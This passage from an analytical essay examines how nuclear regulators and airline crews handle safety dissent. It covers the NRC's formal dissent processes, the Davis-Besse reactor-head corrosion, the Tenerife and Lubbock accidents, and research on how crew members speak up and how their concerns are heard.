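As in aviation, the remedy comes after the harm. A dismissed engineer may wait a long time for a ruling and must show that the dismissal was connected to the safety concern, though the employer will usually give another reason. The NRC's penalties make retaliation riskier for the owner, but they don't establish whether the engineer's objection was right.

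### How NRC staff can object

The NRC also has two formal dissent processes for its own specialists who disagree with their managers. These written procedures record a technical disagreement and require someone other than the first decision-maker to answer it. Specialists can use non-concurrence to object to a draft document, or a differing professional opinion to object to a position the agency has already taken.

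Suppose a plant asks to keep using an ageing component, and an NRC metallurgist thinks her colleagues have underestimated how fast its cracks will grow. Under the NRC's non-concurrence directive (2020), she must normally try informal discussion first. If that fails, she waits until the draft approval circulates for concurrence, when staff sign to show that they agree. She then tells her supervisor and the manager due to sign the document that she will not concur. She can do this if she wrote, contributed to or reviewed the draft, or if it needs her concurrence, but not if she is a contractor.

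The objecting employee normally has five business days to set out her reasons on a form, and her supervisor adds comments. The official who runs the programme may arrange a meeting to see if the two sides can agree. Otherwise a coordinator organises a review and records the response on her form. The approver, a senior executive ranking above the manager who will sign the document, then examines it. The document normally waits until the review is finished, and managers may not hold her responsible for the delay. If the document goes to the commissioners, who head the agency, her form goes with it.

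She could instead ask to have her name taken off the draft. Her supervisor would have to tell the signer why, but she would not be entitled to a written answer.

If the agency approves the component anyway, the metallurgist can submit a differing professional opinion. Under the NRC (2023) directive, both employees and contractors can do this, but not anonymously. The programme manager checks that the issue qualifies and may again look for a quick settlement. If the issue qualifies but isn't settled, the case goes to the head of an NRC office or region, or a deputy. That executive, the programme staff and the metallurgist set up a panel of specialists independent of the dispute. After the panel reports its conclusions, the executive makes a decision and gives her the reasons in writing.

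An objector who still disagrees can appeal to the executive director for operations, the agency's most senior staff official. Appeals about offices that report directly to the commissioners go to the commissioners instead. Contractors cannot appeal. The 2023 goals were 135 business days for a decision and 77 for an appeal, about ten months in all, but senior officials are supposed to act sooner if the danger looks immediate. An objector can also go to the agency's inspector general or to Congress at any point.

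The panel gives a non-technical leader a written opinion from independent experts on whether the objection is right, which a cockpit crew cannot provide. But the panel only advises. An executive still makes the decision and may have reasons to prefer the original position.

### Faster answers to dissent

The NRC began accepting differing professional opinions in about 1976, after some of its staff aired technical concerns in public. According to the NRC's *Internal Safety Culture Task Force Final Report Appendices*, its inspector general found in 2000 that employees thought the system was slow and ineffective, and believed that people who used it suffered retaliation. A review panel recommended a simpler process in 2002, and the agency created a manager's position to run it.

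Slowness remained the main complaint. In *Improving Nuclear Regulatory Commission Organizational Culture*, Lutz and Cole (2025) reported the views of former NRC commissioners, executives and staff, who valued the process but said that cases could take years. One said, "I shudder to think about what would happen if you didn't have a DPO." Others complained that minor issues took as much work as serious ones. Some blamed managers who "aren't technical enough to quash staff". This is a real difficulty, because a manager who cannot tell a weak objection from a strong one may leave both unresolved. The group was weighted towards people who had run the agency, and its host, the Nuclear Innovation Alliance, campaigns for quicker licensing.

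Lutz and Cole also recommended borrowing a step from non-concurrence, in which the manager has to summarise the objection in their own words and the objector has to confirm that the manager has understood it. This shows whether the manager has grasped the point, though it does not make them an expert.

In March 2026 the NRC changed both processes. Nuclear News' *NRC rolls out changes to Differing Views Program* (2026) reported that non-concurrences had been taking 59 business days and that the agency now aimed to finish them in 11 to 15. For differing professional opinions, the goal fell from 135 business days to between 11 and 21. Staff now rank each case by safety significance, check whether the agency has already dealt with the issue, and work on the case full time. Mike King, the executive director for operations, said that many past cases were "not all that safety significant".

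Some of this is clearly an improvement, because a late answer can be useless. But there is little evidence that the new process works. The NRC had tried it on two non-concurrences, which took an average of 7.5 business days, and speed alone does not show whether the answers were good. Ranking cases by significance is also hard, because the two sides often disagree about how significant the issue is. If the metallurgist's managers had thought the cracks were serious, she would not have needed to object. Staff used the two processes only about ten times a year, so the delays can have affected few of the agency's thousands of decisions.

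Congress and the president had both pushed for the change. The 2024 ADVANCE Act required the NRC to keep the delay caused by a dissent in proportion to its safety significance. In May 2025 an executive order gave the NRC 18 months to decide on new reactors and 12 months to decide on licence renewals, according to Power Magazine's *NRC Launches Major Reorganization as Licensing Deadlines and Reform Workload Intensify* (2026). A non-concurrence lasting 59 business days would use up nearly a quarter of the time allowed for a renewal.

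Meanwhile, the agency has been losing the people who sit on panels. Commissioner Bradley Crowell told senators in May 2026 that it had lost 510 employees in 16 months, many of them senior experts, and hired 59, according to FedScoop's *NRC efficiency plan to reuse DOE, DOD data met with skepticism*. The chairman, Ho Nieh, assured the senators that reviews would remain rigorous. Both could be right for now, but the quality of an independent panel depends on the specialists who remain to serve on it.

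### Davis-Besse

Many of these rules already existed when the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio came close to a serious accident. The lid of its reactor vessel, called the head, was a carbon-steel dome with a thin stainless-steel lining, and nozzles for the control rods passed through it. The cooling water contained boric acid, which can eat away carbon steel when it leaks and dries. One nozzle had cracked and had been leaking for years.

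On 6 March 2002 workers at the plant found a cavity the size of an American football beside it. The acid had eaten through more than six inches of steel, leaving only the lining, about three-eighths of an inch thick, to hold back water at about 150 times atmospheric pressure. If the lining had burst, the plant would have depended on emergency cooling to keep the core from melting.

The operators' stop authority did not help, because nothing in the control room indicated a need for a shutdown. The plant's licence allowed up to one gallon a minute of leakage from unidentified sources. Davis-Besse was losing perhaps a fifth of that, which was more than before. The licence allowed no leakage through the wall of the reactor system, but no one could apply that rule without knowing where the water was coming from.

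Other people had better clues. During a shutdown in 2000, workers saw rust-coloured deposits of boric acid flowing down the outside of the head. Staff also had to keep cleaning boric acid off the building's air coolers and replacing radiation monitor filters clogged with rust. Managers blamed leaks from joints above the head, a familiar problem. They also kept postponing a plan to make the head easier to inspect and clean by cutting larger openings in the structure around it. The plant later acknowledged that it had treated symptoms instead of causes and had paid too little attention to nuclear safety.

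This was mainly a failure of safety listening and of curiosity. People recorded the deposits, the dirty coolers and the filters, but the plant treated each as a maintenance job. Nobody with the power to keep the reactor shut down insisted on seeing the head's bare metal before restart. Conservative decision-making should have required managers to show that the head was sound, but in practice the burden of proof fell on anyone who doubted it.

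The NRC made a similar mistake. In August 2001, after dangerous cracks were found in the nozzles at another plant, the agency asked owners of the most vulnerable reactors to inspect their nozzles by the end of the year. FirstEnergy, which owned Davis-Besse, wanted to wait until a refuelling shutdown planned for the end of March. NRC staff drafted an order to close the plant, but senior officials never issued it and agreed to a shutdown on 16 February. The agency's inspector general later concluded that concern about the owner's costs had strongly influenced this decision, and that the NRC had in effect demanded absolute proof of danger before acting. The NRC's chairman disputed the findings.

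The NRC's investigators also found that the agency had failed to put together information it already had. Its formal dissent process offered little help, since the inspector general had reported a year earlier that staff thought it ineffective and risky to use. FirstEnergy later admitted that its employees had given the agency false information about past inspections of the head, and juries convicted two former employees. An honest expert panel could have reached the wrong answer from those records, so someone had to inspect the head itself.

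The plant stayed shut for two years. The NRC ordered operators of similar reactors to inspect the reactor heads regularly and fined FirstEnergy $5.45 million, and the company paid another $28 million to avoid prosecution. INPO's 2004 principles were also a response to Davis-Besse. In 2006 the NRC changed its inspections so that staff could detect signs of a weak safety culture earlier, and could assess a plant's culture themselves if its performance became bad enough. Inspectors now check whether several findings share an underlying cause, and the NRC raises a formal issue if the pattern persists through at least three consecutive assessment letters.

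This method depends on inspectors writing down small problems. In 2026 the commissioners approved new criteria for which problems to document, and the NRC expects fewer findings of very low safety significance, according to Morgan Lewis' *Continuing Its Reform Push, NRC Approves Significant Revisions to Reactor Oversight Process* (2026). The NRC notes that owners must still correct every violation and that inspectors will have more time for serious matters. But at Davis-Besse a clogged filter or a dirty air cooler looked minor on its own, and under the new criteria inspectors may have fewer records of such problems to connect.

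## What accident investigations and cockpit recordings show

After Davis-Besse, investigators had to work out from paperwork and interviews who had known what. Airliners, by contrast, carry a cockpit voice recorder that stores the crew's conversation and any alarms, so after a crash investigators can often establish who raised a concern, when they raised it to the second, and how the captain answered.

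### Tenerife

On 27 March 1977 two Boeing 747s, one from KLM and one from Pan Am, collided in fog on the runway of Los Rodeos airport on Tenerife, killing 583 people in what is still the deadliest accident in aviation. Both had been heading for Gran Canaria, but a bomb had closed the airport there. Diverted aircraft filled the taxiway at Los Rodeos, so departing crews had to taxi along the runway. The KLM crew had reached the far end and turned round for take-off while the Pan Am crew were still on the runway, looking for their exit.

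The KLM captain was one of the airline's most senior instructors. His first officer had fewer than 100 hours on the 747, and the captain had recently qualified him to fly it. When the captain began to advance the throttles, the first officer told him they had no clearance yet. The captain heeded this first challenge, stopped, and told him to ask for it.

The controller replied with the route to follow after take-off, but did not give permission to take off. The captain released the brakes and said they were going while the first officer was still reading the route back. The first officer did not object. He ended his message by saying they were "now at take-off", which the controller took to mean that they were waiting at the start of the runway. The controller told them to stand by, but the Pan Am crew radioed at the same moment that they were still on the runway, and each message partly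 blocked the other.

Seconds later the Pan Am crew promised to report when they were clear. The KLM flight engineer heard this and asked his captain whether the other aircraft was not clear yet. The captain did not catch the question, so the engineer repeated it. The captain answered with an emphatic yes, meaning the runway was clear, and neither of the others pressed him. The aircraft collided about fifteen seconds later.

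Spanish investigators mainly blamed the captain's decision to take off without clearance, while the Dutch authorities put more weight on the misunderstanding over the radio. Weick (1990), in *The Vulnerable System*, treated the authority gradient as one part of a wider breakdown. The diversion had interrupted the crew's plans, the fog was getting worse, and the crew risked being stranded overnight by strict Dutch limits on working hours. Weick argued that this kind of stress narrows people's attention and makes them fall back on their oldest habits. The captain had spent much of his time training pilots in a simulator, where crews do not wait for a real controller. Weick also thought that stress had made the three men behave less like a team and more like a boss with two subordinates. If he was right, stress makes captains more likely to need correction and crews less likely to offer it.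 His account is an interpretation of published reports, and nobody from the KLM cockpit survived to confirm it.

### Empire Airlines at Lubbock

By 2009 US airlines had to teach crew resource management (CRM). At 04:37 on 27 January that year, an Empire Airlines turboprop carrying cargo for FedEx crashed short of the runway at Lubbock, Texas, in freezing drizzle. According to the NTSB's *Crash During Approach to Landing* (2011), the captain had more than six times as many flying hours as his first officer and had worked for 30 years in the Pacific Northwest and Alaska, where ice is common. Colleagues called him a "guru". The first officer had only 130 hours on this type of aircraft and had seldom flown in ice before joining the airline six months earlier.

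The first officer was flying the approach when the captain noticed that the flaps had not extended properly. They had been trained to go around and consult a handbook. Instead, the captain took out a flashlight and began checking circuit breakers behind her seat, without telling her what he planned to do. Neither pilot watched the speed, which fell to 125 knots, below the published minimum of 143 for flying in ice with the flaps up. The stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of an approaching stall, then went off, giving them another reason to go around.

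Ten seconds later she asked, "should I go around". The captain said "no" and then "keep descending". She said, "we're getting close here," in a strained voice, and when he offered to finish the approach she accepted. At 500 feet the aircraft was descending at 2,050 feet a minute, about twice the usual limit for a stabilised approach, and a pull-up alarm sounded, but the captain carried on. The aircraft stalled and hit the ground 47 seconds after her question, and both pilots survived.

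Much of what the rulebooks recommend was in place at Lubbock. The captain had told the first officer at the start of the trip to speak up if she saw him do anything wrong, and she said she would feel comfortable correcting him. The procedures clearly called for a go-around, and she could have started one herself because she was at the controls.

She told investigators that she had asked as a way of saying, "without stepping on toes", that she wanted to go around. When the captain refused, she assumed that he had a good reason. She was still worried after he took over and felt that she should have called for a go-around again, but could not explain why she hadn't. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, the NTSB attributed her silence to the steep authority gradient and noted that her CRM training had included no role-playing. The Board also cited a 1996 accident at Houston in which a Continental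 captain rejected a first officer's request to go around and the first officer did not press it.

"Steep authority gradient" describes the difference between the two pilots well, but the term covers both fear and trust, and the first officer's account contains more trust. The captain's judgment about ice normally deserved it. The NTSB also listed fatigue as a contributing factor and thought it had probably impaired the captain's performance. He may have been concentrating mostly on the flaps when he answered "no". Either pilot might have saved the aircraft, the first officer by being bolder or the captain by asking why she wanted to go around.

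### The NTSB's study of 37 accidents

Famous cases can't show how often challenge fails, because people choose them for the lesson they teach. The NTSB's *A review of flightcrew-involved, major accidents of U.S. air carriers* (1994) was more systematic. US airlines had 293 accidents between 1978 and 1990, and the NTSB carried out major investigations of 75 of them. The review covered all 37 in which the NTSB had cited the crew's actions as a cause or contributing factor, including United 173. One of the 37 was technically an incident rather than an accident.

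The study's manager searched each investigation for errors, using a method that four specialists had developed. An error was something a crew member did wrong, did inadequately or failed to do. The manager took some errors directly from the accident reports and found others by comparing the cockpit recording with the airline's manual. For example, if the manual required the monitoring pilot to call out a speed 10 knots too high and the recording contained no such call, the missing call counted as an error.

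The NTSB identified 302 errors in the 37 accidents. It classed 232 as primary errors, such as flying too fast or skipping a checklist. The other 70 were failures by a second crew member to notice or challenge a primary error, and they occurred in 31 of the accidents. First officers made 54 of these, captains ten and flight engineers six. In 53 of the 70 cases, the NTSB had named the primary error as a cause of the accident.

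Crews were much worse at catching some kinds of error than others, as the NTSB's counts show.

| Kind of primary error | Errors made | Recorded as unchallenged | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Procedures, such as callouts and checklists | 73 | 11 | 15% |
| Tactical decisions, such as continuing an unstable approach | 51 | 28 | 55% |
| Handling the aircraft | 46 | 9 | 20% |
| Awareness of the situation, such as descending too early | 19 | 13 | 68% |
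| Communication | 13 | 5 | 38% |
| Operating the aircraft's systems | 13 | 1 | 8% |
| Sharing out tasks | 11 | 0 | 0% |
| Navigation | 6 | 3 | 50% |

The shares are rough and probably too low, because the NTSB recorded a failure to challenge only where the evidence was clear, and counted only one failure when several similar errors occurred together. Even so, the difference between procedures and decisions is large. Captains made 49 of the 51 tactical errors. Most of the unchallenged ones were omissions, in which the captain continued with a plan that needed changing. The NTSB suggested two reasons why these are hard to challenge. A first officer who questions a decision may seem to be questioning the captain's authority, whereas a reminder about a switch causes no offence. And when a captain fails to act, there is often no particular moment to object, so the first officer waits, hoping the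 captain is about to act. This is a good argument for fixed gates on the approach, which give the first officer a definite point at which to object.

In more than 80 per cent of the accidents, the captain was flying and the first officer was monitoring. Pilots usually take turns flying, so one would expect about half. The NTSB declined to draw any conclusion from the figure, including that crews are safer when the first officer flies and the captain monitors, because there were too few accidents with the first officer flying to compare the two arrangements.

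The crews were also unusually new to each other. In seven of the 16 accidents for which this information was available, the captain and first officer were on their first flight together. At four airlines the NTSB used for comparison, such pairings made up 3 to 11 per cent of flights. More than half of the first officers were in their first year in the job. A new first officer flying with an unfamiliar captain has little idea how the captain will take a correction. But unfamiliar crews may also coordinate less well for reasons unrelated to rank.

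However, the 70 failures cannot all be attributed to fear of speaking up, because the NTSB could not tell from the recordings whether the second crew member had noticed the error and kept quiet or had never noticed it. The study also does not show that 84 per cent of all crews challenge badly, because it includes only flights that ended in a serious accident partly through the crew's fault. A first officer who catches a captain's mistake usually prevents the accident, so the flight is not in the sample.

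### What 172 crews said before they crashed

If silence caused most of these accidents, many recordings should contain no warning. Noort, Reader and Gillespie (2021), in *Safety voice and safety listening during aviation accidents*, looked for warnings in 172 transcripts of accidents from 1962 to 2018, involving airlines from 42 countries. They started with 372 transcripts found on three public websites and excluded duplicates, those they could not retrieve and those not in English. The accidents in the final sample killed 11,001 people, roughly 15 per cent of all deaths in commercial and corporate aviation over the period.

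The researchers split each transcript into turns, each consisting of everything one person says before somebody else speaks. They analysed 14,128 turns by captains, first officers and flight engineers. Research assistants marked a turn as safety voice if the speaker raised a possible danger or expressed concern, but excluded routine checklist talk. They then scored the response to each instance of safety voice over the next three turns, giving −1 for rejecting the concern, 0 for ignoring it, 1 for agreeing with it and 2 for acting on it at once. The two main figures for each transcript were the share of turns that contained safety voice and the average response score.

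Someone spoke up about a hazard in all but two of the accidents. One of the two was Air India 182, which a bomb destroyed in flight, so its crew had no hazard to report. About 14 per cent of speaking turns in the transcripts contained a warning, but the share ranged from about 1 to 67 per cent.

Crew members often spoke up too late to help. The co-pilot of a US Air Force aircraft remarked, "lot of birds here," and the captain agreed, but they had no time to avoid the birds and 24 people died. In other cases nobody took notice. Before Kalitta 808 stalled, its flight engineer twice warned that the speed was low while the captain searched for a strobe light marking the approach, asking, "Where's the strobe?"

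Noort and colleagues also looked at changes over time, taking 1981 as the approximate start of CRM. After that, warnings made up a smaller share of the talk, though the researchers had expected them to become more common. Responses to warnings became more favourable. The researchers suggest that crews may have had to repeat themselves less because they were listened to more, or that the most effective warnings prevented accidents and so kept those flights out of the data.

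Finally, they compared the crews' behaviour with power distance, the degree to which a society accepts unequal power as normal. They gave each crew the score of the country where its airline was registered, using Geert Hofstede's national index. A rise of 50 points, half the scale, cut the odds that a junior's turn contained a warning by about a third. Captains in high-scoring countries voiced more concerns. But power distance had almost no connection with how well anyone listened to juniors, although the researchers had expected leaders in more hierarchical countries to listen worse and so discourage warnings.

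### How far to trust the results

The finding that somebody nearly always speaks up is fairly secure but limited, because a single remark in an entire transcript counts as speaking up, even if it comes seconds before impact. Noort and colleagues contrast the finding with earlier research in which people voiced only about 44 per cent of their concerns. The two figures measure different things, since recordings don't capture concerns that crew members kept to themselves. A first officer who voiced only one concern out of five would still count as having spoken up.

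The researchers had no recordings of normal flights or near misses, which airlines guard closely, so it is impossible to tell whether crews that crash speak up more or less than other crews. In their description of the dataset, *Cockpit voice recorder transcript data* (2021), they say that adding routine flights would help clarify how communication prevents accidents.

The researchers checked whether two coders agreed on what counted as a warning, but only on two transcripts, containing 291 turns. Agreement was reasonable, at 0.62 on a scale where 1 is perfect. They published no such figure for scoring responses, which takes more judgment. For example, when Tower Air 41's first officer said he doubted the crew could run up the engines much before take-off, the captain agreed and said they would do the best they could. The researchers counted this as a favourable response, though the captain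 changed nothing.

The paper's weakest claim is that poor listening reduced the amount of safety voice, or speaking up about safety. It reports a regression coefficient of −0.200. On the scale as described, a higher score means better listening, so a negative coefficient would mean that crews whose warnings got a better response gave fewer of them, the opposite of the claim. The claim would be right if the researchers had reversed the scale for this test, but the paper does not mention doing so. The result without a reversal is also plausible, since a captain who acts on the first warning removes the need for a second. In either direction, the relationship accounts for only 4 per cent of the variation between transcripts. The test also used averages over whole transcripts, so it cannot establish whether a bad response came before the silence it supposedly caused.

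The evidence that listening improved has another problem. The paper reports F(1, 133) = 1.685 with p < 0.001, but that F statistic would give a p-value of about 0.2. The statistics for the finding that juniors were listened to less well than captains are inconsistent in the same way. The degrees of freedom may be misprinted, but as published, neither result is strong evidence.

The fall in safety voice is statistically much stronger, though it may not have much to do with CRM. Airlines adopted the training at different times, and flight engineers, who had supplied some of the warnings, gradually disappeared from cockpits. The measure also depends on how much of the flight a transcript covers. A transcript of only the last minute will contain a higher proportion of warnings than one that begins with half an hour of routine talk. If published transcripts became longer over the years, the share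 of warnings would fall even if crews behaved as before.

The average response to a concern was favourable, at 0.89, close to the score for agreement, although the paper's discussion stresses that captains and crews often ignored or rejected concerns. The 33 accidents with repeated poor listening matter, but in 82 others every response was favourable and the accident still happened.

The link between national power distance and juniors' silence is weak enough that it might disappear if the data included a few different accidents. A national score is also a poor predictor of how an individual first officer will behave, and either pilot may come from a different country than the airline.

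### What counts as listening

Whether the listener agrees is an odd measure of listening, because the person speaking up may be wrong. *Safety listening in organizations* (Pandolfo, Reader and Gillespie, 2025) found 36 terms or definitions for responses to safety concerns, most of them about the listener's motives. Researchers had generally relied on surveys and interviews, which measure whether people feel heard. Pandolfo and her colleagues proposed studying what the listener does.

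*Safety listening in high-risk situations* (2025) examined 45 transcripts, including some from near misses. A third of the cases ended in deaths, a third in damage without deaths and a third in neither. *The Ecological Assessment of Responses to Speaking-up tool* (2025) describes a coding scheme that the same researchers then developed. The scheme has four kinds of good listening: acting on the concern, declining it because it is mistaken, asking a question about it and adding information that helps the crew understand it. The two bad kinds are dismissing the concern, which includes ignoring it, and token listening, in which the listener agrees but does not follow through.

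The distinction between declining a concern and dismissing it is useful for any leader. A captain who says "no, the other gauge is normal, look" has declined the first officer's concern but has listened to it. The bare "no" at Lubbock probably counts as dismissal. Declining a concern is good listening only if the concern is mistaken, and the listener has to know enough to tell.

The scheme also covers what people do after a bad response. They may escalate by repeating the concern more urgently, or somebody else may amplify it, as happened when Air Canada 759's crew lined up to land on a taxiway where four aircraft were waiting. The crew didn't realize it was a taxiway. They told the controller that they could see lights on the runway, and the controller assured them that the runway was empty. A pilot in one of the waiting aircraft, who had a better view, then said on the radio, "Where's this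 guy going? He's on the taxiway!" The controller ordered the Air Canada crew to go around.

Three coders tested the final scheme on 110 new transcripts. Their agreement was 0.77 on a scale where 1 is perfect, and a fourth coder who had not helped to develop the scheme did about as well on 50 of them. This is a much better check than the one on the 2021 study. The coders had the most trouble with declining, dismissing and token listening, which were rare but matter most in deciding whether a captain brushed somebody off. Of the 150 incidents used to refine and test the scheme, 128 happened in American airspace.

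Pandolfo's doctoral thesis, *Safety listening* (2025), applied the scheme to 412 incidents. She found that good listening helped crews regain an accurate picture of their situation, and that incidents in which they regained it were less severe. This account is more plausible than one in which listening works by making people feel valued. At Portland, for example, a captain who asked how many minutes of fuel remained would have learned what he needed to know, regardless of how he felt about his flight engineer.

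The thesis is under embargo until February 2028 and its abstract gives no effect sizes, so it is hard to say how much difference listening made. There is also a risk of circular reasoning, because the researchers developed the scheme by counting only concerns that official reports had later connected with the cause of the incident. Coders can often see how the flight ended, and a captain's reply looks more dismissive when they know the first officer was right. Emergencies that leave more time for questions may also be less severe to begin with.

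### When a hint counts as a challenge

The NTSB found failures of monitoring or challenge in 31 of 37 accidents, and Noort and colleagues found people speaking up in 170 of 172. Both findings can be true of the same flight, because someone can speak up too late. Noort and colleagues cite Portland as an example of safety voice that led to immediate action. They quote the first officer telling the captain, "We can't make anything," and the captain telling him to declare a mayday, when the engines were already failing. The NTSB describes an unnamed accident, almost certainly Portland, as a failed challenge because the first officer had not expressed his concern about the remaining fuel in time.

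Noort and colleagues used a looser standard than the NTSB. They looked for any mention of a danger, while the NTSB looked at whether someone had challenged each error in time. The first officer's question at Lubbock and the flight engineer's at Tenerife would both meet the looser standard, since each raised a real hazard before the crash. Neither was a full challenge, because neither speaker told the captain what was wrong and what he had to do about it.

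Together, the studies suggest that complete silence is rarer than the usual stories about timid copilots imply. More often, somebody mentions the hazard too late, or as a question that a busy captain can answer in one word. The failure is partly in speaking clearly and partly in listening, and the recordings do not show how much each contributes. To judge its cockpits, an airline would therefore have to look at whether junior crew members tell the captain what needs to change while there is still time, and whether the captain finds out what they mean, rather than count how often they speak.

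Hints may also work much better than accident records suggest. If a first officer asks "Should I go around?" and the captain says yes, the aircraft climbs away and lands safely later, so no investigator transcribes the conversation.

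## What experiments on speaking up and listening show

Unlike accident investigators, experimenters can give many people the same mistake to correct and can record what each person does. They can also change one thing at a time, such as the speaker's rank.

### When the captain stops flying

In the 1970s, researchers had captains pretend to lose consciousness during landings in a flight simulator. Nearly one in four first officers failed to take over the controls, according to *Are there two pilots in the cockpit?* (2018), an article from the academic news site The Conversation. The article suggests that first officers can feel less responsible for the flight than the captain, or less entitled to act.

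This explanation is plausible but incomplete, because an unconscious captain cannot disapprove. Some of the first officers may not have realised in time that anything was wrong. Besco (1990), in *Subtle Incapacitation Of Pilots*, pointed out that a slow decline caused by fatigue or medication is much harder to spot than a sudden illness. He also thought most captains constantly watched their juniors for poor performance, whereas airlines had begun training juniors to watch captains for it only in the previous decade. If he was right, the authority gradient affects whom people think to check, before they have to decide whether to speak up.

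A rehearsed procedure should help a good deal with this kind of failure. Under the two-challenge rule, for example, a captain's silence is a reason to take over. The *Manual of Civil Aviation Medicine*, published by the UN's aviation agency, even claims that training can virtually eliminate the risk from a physically incapacitated pilot when another pilot is aboard. It calls a 1984 report by a British airline's medical director the most comprehensive study of the subject. The report covered more than 1,300 subtle incapacitations that the airline staged during pilots' routine simulator checks.

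A captain who is healthy and mistaken is harder to deal with, because he can answer back.

### Pilots who are too busy to check

Pilots also miss each other's errors because they have too much to do. Ruffell Smith (1979), in *A simulator study of the interaction of pilot workload with errors*, had crews fly a full simulated airline trip at two levels of workload. Crews differed greatly in how many errors they made, but the average rose with the workload. He did not vary the pilots' ranks, so the experiment did not directly test deference. Its results still mean that a first officer who fails to correct a captain during a busy descent may be overloaded rather than intimidated.

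Observers have run into the same difficulty on real flights. *Designing a Better Error Trap* (Berman and Dismukes, 2010) describes observations of crews on 60 flights at three airlines. The crews caught only 18 per cent of the 899 recorded deviations from what the pilots should have done. Many of the deviations were minor. In 137 cases, for instance, a pilot omitted or delayed the callout due 1,000 feet before reaching an assigned altitude, perhaps sometimes because the radio was more urgent.

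When captains were monitoring, they caught 27.9 per cent of the deviations made by first officers who were flying. First officers caught only 12.1 per cent when the roles were reversed. Berman and Dismukes noted that earlier simulator and accident studies had found a similar gap. From the observer's seat, however, they could not tell whether a pilot had missed an error or had noticed it and kept quiet. Captains usually have more experience, so they may notice more errors.

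The research review that Werfelman reported also cites a 2010 study of correction in the other direction, by the pilot at the controls. Captains and first officers in that role were equally unlikely to challenge errors by the pilot monitoring. The reviewers suggested that whoever is flying is too busy to check the other pilot's work. Rank may therefore matter most when the person checking has attention to spare.

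### What pilots say when they know something is wrong

Fischer and Orasanu (1999), in *Cultural Diversity and Crew Communication*, told pilots what was wrong so that they didn't have to notice the error themselves. They gave eight written incidents to 69 captains and 88 first officers, all men, from three US airlines. In each incident, the other pilot was flying and had made a mistake or overlooked something. In one, he was heading towards heavy rain 25 miles ahead, with thunderstorms reported in the area. Participants wrote down exactly what they would say to keep the aircraft out of the rain.

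The researchers sorted the answers into eight kinds. The examples here are adapted from theirs.

| Kind of wording | What the monitoring pilot might say |
|---|---|
| Command | "Turn 30 degrees right." |
| Crew obligation | "We need to turn away from that now." |
| Crew suggestion | "Let's go round it." |
| Preference | "I think a turn would be sensible." |
| Query | "Which way do you want to turn?" |
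| Hint | "That looks nasty up ahead." |
| Announcing one's own action | "I'll get us clearance to go round." |
| Asking permission | "Do you want me to ask for clearance?" |

Captains most often gave commands, which made up 47 per cent of their requests in low-risk incidents and 63 per cent in high-risk ones. First officers mostly hinted. They told the captain what the crew needed to do four times as often in high-risk incidents as in low-risk ones, but these statements still made up only 16 per cent of their high-risk requests, and hints remained the most common. Fischer's *Cultural Variability in Crew Discourse* found that when pilots proposed to do something themselves, first officers asked permission 57 per cent of the time, while captains announced what they were going to do 91 per cent of the time.

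Linguists call this softened wording mitigated speech. One explanation is politeness, since pointing out an error may embarrass the person who made it, but the results only partly fit. In low-risk incidents, first officers were more direct about a captain's major errors than about his minor ones, but in high-risk incidents they were less direct about the errors that would embarrass him most. A captain who makes an embarrassing error in a dangerous situation may therefore get a vaguer correction than one who has just overlooked something.

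But when Fischer and Orasanu repeated the experiment with 376 pilots from three European countries, first officers used commands more often than their American counterparts had, and captains hinted more often. In one of the three countries, commands were the first officers' most common choice when the risk was high. Earlier surveys had suggested the opposite pattern, since American pilots reported less hierarchical attitudes than Europeans did. Fischer and Orasanu observed that a pilot's agreement that juniors should question the captain does not show how he would do it.

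### Which wording works

Another 63 pilots, from one US airline, read the same incidents and rated how well each kind of wording would get them to act. Captains imagined hearing it from a first officer, and first officers imagined hearing it from a captain. Both groups rated "we need to" statements above commands, even when the risk was high. Captains also preferred hints and statements of preference to commands and requests for permission.

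Half the pilots read versions that included a reason. They gave higher ratings than the other pilots did and found the wording no less direct. A reason also lets the listener check whether the speaker has understood the problem. In the storm example, a first officer might do best to say, "There's a storm cell 25 miles ahead. We need to turn right."

There are two reasons to doubt that the captains' liking for hints is good news for first officers. The researchers defined an effective remark as one that suited the problem and kept a good atmosphere in the crew, which favored tactful remarks. The captains had also just read a description of the problem, so a hint about it was much easier for them to understand than it would be for a captain looking for a circuit breaker with a flashlight.

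At Lubbock, the first officer asked "should I go around", a request for permission and one of the weaker forms of challenge. "We're too slow, so we need to go around" would have given the captain a reason, and he would have had to dispute the speed or accept the conclusion.

These findings all come from what pilots wrote without time pressure. However, Fischer and Orasanu note that in earlier recordings of simulated flights, captains also spoke more directly than first officers, and both became more direct when something went wrong.

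### Status as an explanation

Milanovich, Driskell and colleagues (1998), in *Status and Cockpit Dynamics*, argued that status is the main cause of these failures, which people often blame on arrogant captains and timid first officers. They drew on a sociological theory that once group members recognise a difference in status, they assume the higher-status person is more competent in general, including at things unrelated to the status. That person's opinions then carry more weight before anyone has said anything useful.

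To test this, they gave student aviators biographies of two colleagues, identical except that one colleague was labelled the pilot and the other the copilot. The students rated both on competence, intelligence, leadership and verbal ability. They also rated teaching ability, which the researchers had chosen because it had nothing to do with flying. The students rated the pilot higher on every measure.

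If a first officer stays quiet because he is timid, he should be timid with everyone. If he stays quiet because of status, he should defer to a captain but speak firmly to someone below him, and he should become more direct when he is promoted. Status should also cause trouble for captains with pleasant manners, because the crew will still assume the captain knows best. This fits the copilot in Foushee's collection who kept his voice down with a captain he found perfectly approachable.

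The two accounts also suggest different remedies. If the problem is timidity, assertiveness training should work well. But if the problem is status, a captain may take a junior's firm objection as a breach of their relationship and become hostile instead of considering whether the objection is right. Milanovich and colleagues cited a case in which this happened. They concluded that training juniors to be assertive would achieve little by itself, which implies that captains need to change how they weigh what juniors tell them.

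The experiment supports the first step of this argument better than the rest, because it measured what students thought of imaginary people, not whom anyone obeyed. The students' inference may also have been reasonable. Captains generally have more experience than first officers, and experienced pilots often teach, so someone who knows nothing else about two people might expect the captain to be the better teacher.

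Fischer and Orasanu offer some independent support. They compared 31 female pilots with men who had similar experience, and found that rank affected how directly pilots spoke but gender did not. This counts against the idea that women pilots are too indirect. It also counts slightly against the broad status theory, which treats gender as another marker of status and so predicts that women would speak less directly. The sample of women is too small to settle the matter.

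### Surgeons who invite correction

If status depends partly on how the junior person sees it, a leader might weaken its effect by what they say. Barzallo Salazar and colleagues tested this in a randomised trial, *Influence of Surgeon Behavior on Trainee Willingness to Speak Up* (2014). Fifty-five medical students assisted a senior surgeon in a simulated operation. The surgeon encouraged some of them to speak up and discouraged the others, then later made a deliberate mistake. Of the students he had encouraged, 82 per cent spoke up, compared with 30 per cent of those he had discouraged.

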